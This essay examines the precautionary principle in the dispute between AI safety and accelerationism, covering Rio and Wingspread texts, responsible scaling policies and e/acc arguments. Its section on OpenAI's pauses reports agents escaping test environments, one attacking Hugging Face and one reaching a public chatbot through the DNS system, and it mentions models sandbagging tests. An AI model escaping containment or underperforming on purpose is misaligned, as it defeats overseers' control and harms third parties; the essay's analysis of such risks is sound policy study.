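# The precautionary principle in the dispute between AI safety and accelerationism

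## What the precautionary principle says and the case for applying it to AI

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental and health policy for cases where an activity may do harm and the science is unsettled. Under its mildest form, scientific uncertainty about a threat is no reason to delay protective measures. Stronger forms require such measures, and some require an activity's proponents to show that it is safe before they proceed. Treaties on chemicals, fish stocks, genetically modified organisms and climate change contain versions of the principle.

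The principle has since become a point of dispute in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want developers to prove their systems safe before they build or release them. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, see the principle as an obstacle to progress, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists it among the enemies in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The principle has more than a dozen wordings, though both camps tend to argue as if it had only one. The two most important here differ on nearly every point relevant to AI.

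### From German air law to Rio and Wingspread

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". In the 1970s, West German lawmakers applied the idea in clean-air legislation, restricting substances they suspected of damaging the environment before the evidence was conclusive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) dates the principle to the 1980s, which fits its arrival in international law better than its German origins.

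The most influential international wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It opens with a duty for states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely and "according to their capabilities", which makes the duty lighter for poor countries. "Approach" is a softer word than "principle", which the United States has opposed in such negotiations because courts can enforce a principle of law.

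The rule in Principle 15 covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such a threat exists, "lack of full scientific certainty" may not serve as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for delay but does not order anyone to act. A government that holds back because a measure costs too much, or because it has more urgent uses for the money, has not broken the rule. Principle 15 also does not address the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and what happens while nobody has it. The declaration treats public participation and impact assessment as separate duties, under Principles 10 and 17.

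Six years later, a meeting of environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, produced a far more demanding text. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), dated 23–25 January, first argues that existing regulation, especially regulation based on risk assessment, has failed to protect people and the environment. It then requires corporations, governments, scientists and everyone else to take a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". This applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", whether or not the harm would be serious or permanent. Precautionary measures should be taken even if science has not fully established "some" of the causal links.

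The rest of the Wingspread text has no counterpart in Principle 15. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. The process of applying the principle must be "open, informed and democratic", include the people whom the activity might affect, and examine every alternative, "including no action". The text does not mention cost or set a standard of proof. It therefore leaves open how convincing the proponent's evidence must be, which is a large gap when the principle is applied to AI.

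| | Rio version | Wingspread version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers action | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| What uncertainty does | Gives no excuse for postponing measures | Does not stop measures, which should go ahead |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |
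| Who takes part | States (citizens come in under Principle 10) | An open, democratic process that includes affected parties |

Writers on the subject usually call the Rio version weak and the Wingspread version strong. The strong kind predates Rio. Druzin and colleagues note that the UN's World Charter for Nature declared in 1982 that where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". The European Commission's 2000 communication limits the principle by requiring measures to be proportionate to the level of protection sought and open to review as the science improves, although proportionality, in the Commission's words, "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

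### What each version requires when nobody knows the odds

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that might, with probability p, cause an irreversible loss of 50,000 units. A year of testing costs 10 units and would halve that probability. The expected saving is 25,000p units, so the test is worth its cost whenever p exceeds 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would therefore skip the test at p = 0.01%, where it saves 2.5 units on average, and insist on it at p = 1%, where it saves 250.

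People need a precautionary principle only when they don't know p, as when informed estimates fall anywhere between those two figures and nobody can determine which is right. AI regulators are in a similar position. A UN scientific panel warned that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well and that such evidence has difficulty keeping pace with the technology, Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on 1 July 2026.

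Under a wait-for-evidence rule, the developer releases the model now because nobody has shown that p exceeds 0.04%, the level above which spending 10 units on the test is justified. If p is actually 1%, society has accepted an expected loss of 500 instead of 260, which includes the 10 units for the test. The rule also depends on evidence appearing in some form other than the loss itself.

The Rio version rules out that reasoning. Setting aside that Principle 15 covers only the environment, the trigger is met because the possible loss is irreversible, and not knowing p is no reason to postpone the test. Whether the test then goes ahead depends on what "cost-effective" means. If it means the cheapest way of getting a given reduction in risk, the test qualifies unless someone can halve the danger for less than 10 units. If it means that benefits must exceed costs, the regulator still needs to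 know p, and the principle doesn't help it decide. Druzin and colleagues argue that cost-effectiveness does not amount to cost-benefit analysis, and Principle 15 affects the decision in this example only on their reading. Even then, a government could decline to require the test for some reason other than uncertainty.

Under the Wingspread version, the developer must meet the burden of proof before releasing the model, which requires at least the year of testing. That may not be enough, because the test only halves the chance of harm and the text doesn't specify how much remaining risk is tolerable. On a strict reading, a developer who cannot measure p can never meet the burden, so the model is never released, whatever the consequences of withholding it.

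One can also decide without knowing p by comparing the largest loss each choice could bring. An unnecessary test wastes at most 10 units. Skipping a worthwhile test loses 25,000p minus 10 units, which is 240 if p is 1%. As long as p could plausibly be 1%, testing risks the smaller loss.

But that conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10, which omits the benefits lost when a technology arrives later, including lives not saved. Suppose the model would have done 990 units of good during the year. The total loss from testing is then 1,000 units, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and testing is the worse choice at every value of p between 0.01% and 1%. Accelerationists think the true total is very high.

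### Sunstein's objection and the reply from catastrophe

The harm from delay also underlies the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", in a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote. Applied to the example, his argument is that a strong version requires people to hold back from whatever threatens human health. Releasing an untested model may threaten it, but so may withholding the model, if it would have helped to find a treatment for a disease that is killing people now. Both courses therefore need proof of safety, and neither has it. People who find the principle's guidance clear have probably considered only one of the two risks.

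This objection applies strongly to the Wingspread version, which covers any threat of harm and requires people to examine alternatives, but gives them no way to choose between two dangerous ones. It mostly doesn't apply to the Rio version, which only forbids using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures.

Defenders usually reply by confining the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts a version of this reply in *Laws of Fear*, where he treats the principle as legitimate for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For such risks he favours a large margin of safety and asks regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving it. He calls this an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Druzin and colleagues emphasise this with good reason, because opponents of AI regulation cite the book.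 The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, draws on it to argue that regulators should postpone any rules aimed at existential risk until they know more.

The confined version gives an answer where the broad one gave none, because the two sides of the choice are no longer alike. A year's delay loses what that year would have brought, while extinction loses everything afterwards. This argument requires the harm to be catastrophic as well as irreversible, since the death of a patient whom an earlier treatment would have saved is also irreversible. It therefore fails if delay could itself end in catastrophe, for instance by letting through a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, or by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. Someone who believes either of those things faces the same bind that Sunstein identified in the broad version.

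The condition about probabilities raises a different difficulty, because many AI researchers do estimate them. Druzin and colleagues cite survey respondents who put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. With p at 10%, the test in the example saves 2,500 units, so it is worth running even if it costs 1,000. Those who trust such estimates can make their case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They need the precautionary principle mainly for arguing with people who regard the estimates as guesswork.

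### The legal argument for extending the principle to AI

Druzin and colleagues explicitly use the precautionary principle to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though no treaty sets out this obligation.

The article begins by noting that researchers disagree about whether AI threatens human survival at all, and that precaution is meant for disputed threats, among others. In a 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The article argues that alarm on that scale meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage. It compares the position to that of the small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, whose representative said of waiting for conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

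Applying the principle to AI means extending it beyond environmental law. In support, the article cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization agreement that lets members take provisional food-safety measures when evidence is insufficient, and an EU court's ruling that precaution also protects public health and consumer safety. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked for safety evaluations of robotics and AI in line with the principle. But the article's footnotes also cite a WTO panel, which observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The favourable authorities show that the principle has spread from pollution to hazards in food, medicines and chemicals. Extending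 it from there to the loss of control over a machine is argument by analogy.

Even if the principle applies, it might only permit regulation. To argue that it requires regulation, the article relies on a 2011 ruling by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that a state's duty of due diligence covers "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights also drew on the principle in 2009, when it found that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess an industrial hazard seriously and to inform the public. The argument's last step uses human rights treaties, which bind states and not companies. Because the right to life also obliges a state to protect people from private actors, the state's duty to guard against an AI catastrophe becomes a duty to regulate the firms that build the systems. If a court held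 that the principle only permits regulation, it would still help a state defend its AI rules against a challenge under trade law.

Druzin and colleagues concede that their position on the burden of proof goes beyond settled law. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a treaty but did not therefore reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues prefer a 1995 dissent by the court's Judge Weeramantry, who reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. They apply this reasoning to AI developers and conclude that no AI product should reach the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects.

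Weeramantry's point applies well to AI, since a developer can test its own model in ways that outsiders cannot. The standard of full understanding is much harder to defend. The article itself quotes a warning that not even the creators of today's systems can understand them, so a rule that demanded full understanding would stop harmless releases along with dangerous ones. That is the Wingspread version at its strictest, and it would drop the restriction to catastrophe that answered Sunstein. Critics of responsible scaling policies, in which developers publish the danger levels at which they will add safeguards or stop, also argue about who carries this burden, but they start from companies' promises rather than treaties.

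### Two statements that follow the logic without the name

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. The statement does not mention the precautionary principle, but it calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in".

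Like Wingspread's burden of proof, the demand for consensus blocks development until there is evidence of safety. Wingspread specifies who must produce that evidence but not how much is enough. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires scientific consensus but doesn't specify who must establish it. A developer might therefore satisfy Wingspread by convincing a regulator, but would have to convince most of a scientific field to satisfy the statement. The demand for public buy-in corresponds to Wingspread's democratic process, which requires that affected people take part in the decision but not that they agree. The 2025 statement requires their agreement and prescribes no process for reaching it. In the institute's own US poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This suggests that buy-in is missing for now, though a campaigner's poll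 is limited evidence.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounts to a requirement for adequate safety measures, as quoted in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Either description fits a prohibition that can be lifted under stated conditions. How long it would last depends on whether anyone can bring about the consensus needed to lift it, and the text sets no date for determining whether that is possible.

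The *Statement on Superintelligence* is much narrower in scope than Wingspread, which gives it a better answer to Sunstein. It singles out a technology whose possible harms include extinction, and Hardin stresses that the signatories want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education to go ahead. Delay would then forgo only the benefits that superintelligence would add to those of such tools, though these could still be large.

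The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, is closer to the Rio version. The European Commission's panel of chief scientific advisers and its ethics body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, wrote it jointly. Its abstract does not name the principle either, but refers to "a proportionate, risk-based approach". Under this approach, lower-risk applications may move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. It therefore takes account of reversibility, as Principle 15 does, and proportionality, as the Commission's 2000 communication does. But the abstract also makes safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". If regulators took those words literally, even a low-risk system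 would have to pass a Wingspread-style test first.

The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, a proposal that appears in neither of the 1990s texts. Regulators would then no longer have to rely on a developer's word, but Weeramantry's point still applies, because independent evaluators can only test what developers let them see. The abstract is vaguer about participation. It promises democratic accountability and human agency, and DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a US nonprofit, asks whether that means the agency of the operator, the overseer, or the person on whom the system acts. Unlike Wingspread, the abstract does not include that last person in the process.

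## Do responsible scaling policies reverse the burden of proof?

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, setting out the levels of danger at which it would add safeguards or stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Critics soon objected that these policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because under an RSP a developer carries on until someone shows that its model is dangerous. The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle would require the developer to wait until it could show that its next model was safe.

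The charge of reversing the burden of proof fits some responsible scaling policies better than others. Much depends on what a company does when its test results are inconclusive, and there have been real cases of this since 2025.

### One threshold from test to halt

The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published a week after Anthropic's policy. METR wants a developer to state which findings would make further scaling unsafe, which protections its models need, how it will test for early warning signs, whether it will pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check all this. "Scaling" here means making models more capable by any method. The general form of such a policy is an if-then commitment, in which a named finding triggers a named protective measure.

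One of METR's examples is a language model that could help people make biological weapons. A model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail would give many people expertise that few have now. In an RSP, a developer can make that ability a capability threshold, the level at which an if-then commitment takes effect, and commit to testing for it.

If the model falls short of the threshold, the developer goes on as before. If the model reaches it, the developer must be able to stop any user, inside or outside the company, from getting the model to help with a weapon. It must also be able to stop anyone malicious from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and running it without restrictions. If the developer can't prevent misuse, it may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights as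 well as it can and develop no more models with this ability until its security is good enough. If it can prevent both, it may carry on, and the public gets the medical research that the same knowledge of biology makes possible.

For some abilities, the halt could be very long. METR gives the example of AI that could cause human extinction. Adequate protection might need major advances in basic science, and METR suggests that an RSP might then commit to an indefinite pause.

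These policies are straightforward to apply when a model is clearly above or below the threshold. The burden of proof matters when it is unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, and two policies that look alike can then require opposite actions.

| Test result | Policy: stop if tests show danger | Policy: continue if tests rule danger out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | Continue | Continue |
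| Unclear | Continue | Add safeguards or stop |
| Clearly above the threshold | Add safeguards or stop | Add safeguards or stop |

METR's wording falls between the two policies. It sets the limit at a finding that scaling is unsafe or "strongly might be", so a serious possibility of danger is enough to stop a developer, but a remote one isn't.

### The case that RSPs have it backwards

The critics of 2023 thought that RSPs would work in practice like the more permissive policy. Their strongest argument is that tests can miss dangers. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding none may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt, gave the model poor tools or never thought of the route by which it could do harm. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose. Ignorance of a danger therefore counts in favour of going on, and a developer that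 tests badly gets more freedom than one that tests well.

Other dangerous industries put the burden of proof on the developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designers to show that their designs meet a theoretical core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 years. Critics of RSPs feared that governments would copy them into law, which would let a company keep scaling until auditors proved both that its model was dangerous and that its safeguards were insufficient.

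They also complained that RSPs never state how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organisation first specifies how much and what type of risk it may take, given its obligations and stakeholders' views. It then analyses likelihoods and consequences, compares them with those criteria and decides what to do about the risks. An RSP starts from a model's abilities instead. It might set its threshold at a model that lets most life-science graduates make a weapon, without explaining whether it would be tolerable if only a tenth could. Outsiders could check the threshold against a stated limit, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

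The comparison with ISO 31000 is weaker than it looks as an argument about the burden of proof. The standard lets an organisation choose its own criteria and knowingly retain a risk, so a company could comply while accepting a great deal of danger on everyone else's behalf. The nuclear comparison is better, but engineers can estimate the probability of core damage only because they understand how reactors fail. Requiring such an estimate for frontier models today would probably stop their development, which is what some of the critics want.

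The critics also objected to an exit clause in METR's description. In some scenarios, a developer may keep scaling if it believes that the risks from other developers are unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. But nearly every developer regards itself as more responsible than its rivals, so they could all invoke the clause at once.

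### What the defenders answer

Defenders of RSPs reply that a developer that must test its model before each risky step already carries part of the burden of proof. The claim that a model is too weak to help with a weapon is a safety argument, and a good one as long as it is true. The policy can also set its warning threshold well below the level of real danger.

Anthropic's first policy did this with a buffer. It called for tests each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear. A model that passed could therefore reach at most two-thirds of that amount before the next tests. This holds only if ability rises predictably with effective compute and testers can bring out everything the model can do.

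Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". On paper, this met the critics' demand, at least on the question of whether a model is dangerous, because an unclear result would no longer be enough to proceed without stronger safeguards.

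METR's own defence is mainly political. People who think AI could be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry won't agree on a halt now, but both can accept a halt that takes effect only if tests show the danger is real. METR acknowledges that this works only if the tests are accurate enough. It isn't certain that anyone can build tests that detect the early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

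Demanding proof first is also difficult because evidence of safety might come only from building the models that the rule forbids. Even some people who think developers should bear the burden of proof hesitate over this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, partly addresses this problem by arguing that developers can do risk-management work before the final training run. Such early work helps with planning and safeguards, but less with abilities that nobody expected the finished model to have.

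METR responded to the fear about regulation by saying that RSPs were a first step and no substitute for law. Governments have since built on RSPs. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act have begun to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. As Anthropic describes them, these laws require companies to explain their approach but not to prove a model safe before release, which is closer to what the critics feared than to what they wanted.

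### When Anthropic's tests gave no clear answer

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring it. The new safeguards included classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

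Anthropic reports that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that risks were high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic writes that in these cases it took "a precautionary approach" and applied the safeguards.

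This is good evidence against the charge in its simplest form. Anthropic could not rule the danger out, and it treated its uncertainty as a reason to act. But it acted by adding safeguards rather than halting, and it could add them at what it calls reasonable cost. The case doesn't show what a company would do if the only adequate response were to stop for a year.

Anthropic had also changed the standard shortly beforehand, on 14 May 2025, by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must protect against. It reasoned that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's restrictions across the board, than from theft. That may well be right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a test of readiness when the company that has to pass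 it can rewrite it in the same month.

The unclear results did more damage to METR's political argument. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But its internal uncertainty made for what it called "a weak external case". People who were already worried could cite the tests that its models passed, and everyone else could reply that those tests proved little.

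### What became of the promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said less directly that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, and critics pointed out that a company can't be held to safeguards it hasn't specified. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

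Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that one company might be unable to provide the higher-level safeguards. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited security against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report found to be "currently not possible".

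The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations put the burden of proof on developers. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its model won't significantly raise the chance of the relevant catastrophe. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", so the strictest part of the policy is now only advice.

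Two commitments to delay remain, both about "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

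In both cases, the duty to delay depends on evidence about other companies, which keep much of what they do secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. If it can't tell, neither commitment clearly binds it. Critics originally complained that development could continue when a model's dangers were unknown. Under the current policy, it can also continue because Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors, even if it knows its own model is dangerous.

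Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. METR's exit clause rested on the same worry, which isn't foolish. But METR wanted developers to invoke the clause only after exhausting the alternatives, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy for a situation that by its own account "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

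The new version does add some checks. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk from a model significant, even if other companies' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If it relies heavily on the risk from those other models to justify going ahead, its board must approve the report. The company may also pause for reasons the policy doesn't list. These provisions make it harder for the company to go ahead quietly, but they don't require it to stop.

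### OpenAI's pauses and the turn to safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two kinds of threshold. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A safety advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

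In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down before it knew that a model had crossed the higher threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. The slowdown resembles Anthropic's decision of May 2025, except that OpenAI stopped some work. But the August announcement also cites an incident, so it is unclear whether the preliminary evidence alone would have led OpenAI to slow down.

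In that incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of cyber abilities and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An RSP relies on developers to test for danger before it does harm, but here the test itself led to the harm. A threshold that only restricts deployment would not have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

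A second escape followed on 20 September. An agent working on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it discovered that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Fortune, 2026). According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the task took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

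OpenAI paused because its safety case had failed, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, made before a developer takes a step, that a system is safe enough for that step. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Once that assumption proved false, OpenAI no longer had grounds for continuing, however little harm the agent had done. An if-then commitment tied to dangerous abilities might not have covered the event.

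A safety case thus gives the critics of 2023 much of what they wanted, since the developer has to justify continuing and a gap in its reasoning counts against it. But this one was wrong about network access, and OpenAI learned of the error only when a model exploited it. The company had already tightened its controls after July. A regime that requires developers to make safety arguments still needs someone to find the errors in them before a model exploits them.

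OpenAI wants to make the practice general. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the method that trains models by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's path from research to use by staff to public release. 日本時事新聞 reported that a model must pass a safety review before each move, and that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. Under this rule, an unclear result should count against proceeding.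 OpenAI still sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

Anthropic has since slowed down too. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week postponement of the release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) instead reports a delay to training, which would be a bigger step. Amodei said that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under that condition, the burden is to prove that the safeguards are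 adequate, but Anthropic itself will decide whether that burden has been met.

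## The case against precaution made by Andreessen and effective accelerationists

When Anthropic holds a model back for six weeks, people miss out on the good it would have done in that time. Marc Andreessen bases much of his case against precaution on such losses, which he counts in lives. The founders of effective accelerationism, whom he lists among his "patron saints", reach a similar conclusion from a theory about markets and evolution.

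### The cost-of-delay argument

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) sets out what he opposes in a section called "The Enemy". The precautionary principle first appears there in a list of names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, next to "existential risk", "sustainability" and "risk management". A few lines later he writes that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", that its inventors wanted to stop the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and that it is "deeply immoral". He gives no endnotes for these claims, only a list of people to read.

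Andreessen doesn't specify which version of the principle he means. In an online conversation with e/acc's founders earlier that year, he described it as a presumption that anything new is bad, according to a volunteer's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). That is close to the Wingspread version, under which the first people to use fire would have had to show that it was safe and would surely have failed. The Rio version would have called for cost-effective measures, such as containing the fire in a hearth.

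In a separate section of the manifesto, on intelligence, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He calls it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, goes a little further than he did, because his charge applies to regulation only if it slows AI down.

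Together, the two passages make one argument:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. The later it arrives, the more people die in the meantime.
3. Whoever delays it is responsible for those deaths.
4. The precautionary principle delays AI and leaves those deaths out of account.

Andreessen concludes that we should get rid of the principle. Calling the deaths "murder" adds little to his argument, because a regulator ought to count them whatever they are called. Premise 4 is fair to the Wingspread text, which doesn't mention what is lost by holding back, but less fair to Rio's. The larger problem is that the argument leaves out a premise it needs, that going faster won't kill more people than it saves.

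Whether a delay saves lives on balance depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a year's delay causes a million deaths, but safety work during that year reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay saves lives on balance if it cuts that chance by more than 1 in 8,000. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who expects the year to make no difference to safety should oppose the delay, however few deaths it causes. The threshold also rises if one year turns into fifty, which is roughly what Andreessen thinks happened to nuclear power.

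Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If so, the public bears most of the loss from delay, and Andreessen's objection to it is more than an investor's complaint. But a developer would also bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, which gives it too little reason to be careful.

### Why e/acc's founders don't want growth steered

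Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces much of the first post, a list of theses by a user called swarthy, who claims that technology and markets form a force that "cannot be stopped". As technology advances, swarthy writes, "it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life", but trying to stall progress "isn't risk free" either. The movement therefore began by conceding the danger that worries AI safety researchers. The claim that progress cannot be stopped also weakens the case against slowing down, because if nobody can stop AI, nobody can permanently prevent its benefits.

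On 10 July, bayeslord and Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and that life, intelligence and companies are successively better ways of doing so. It also treats capitalism as a form of intelligence, since capitalism moves resources to whatever proves useful. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe". A reader replied beneath the notes with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's nutrients will return to the ecosystem. The reply is a good one, since a physical tendency may be bad for people.

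Verdon and bayeslord also argue against steering on grounds that don't depend on the physics. They think regulators see only part of the economy and predict the effects of their rules with models too simple for a chaotic system. They also think rules reduce variety. In their notes, they borrow Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they take to mean that the rate at which a population's average fitness rises is proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every laboratory has to build AI in the same approved way, competition has less to select from and improvement slows. In the 2023 conversation, Verdon gave the example of the pandemic, when American states tried different policies and could learn from the results, while China imposed a single policy.

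But selection works by discarding failures, so somebody has to survive them. If one state gets its pandemic policy badly wrong, the other forty-nine can learn from it. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to adopt a better design. Verdon accepts that more variety means more potential for harm, but says it also means more potential for good. That is a reasonable answer for losses people can recover from, but the catastrophe-only version of the principle doesn't cover those losses.

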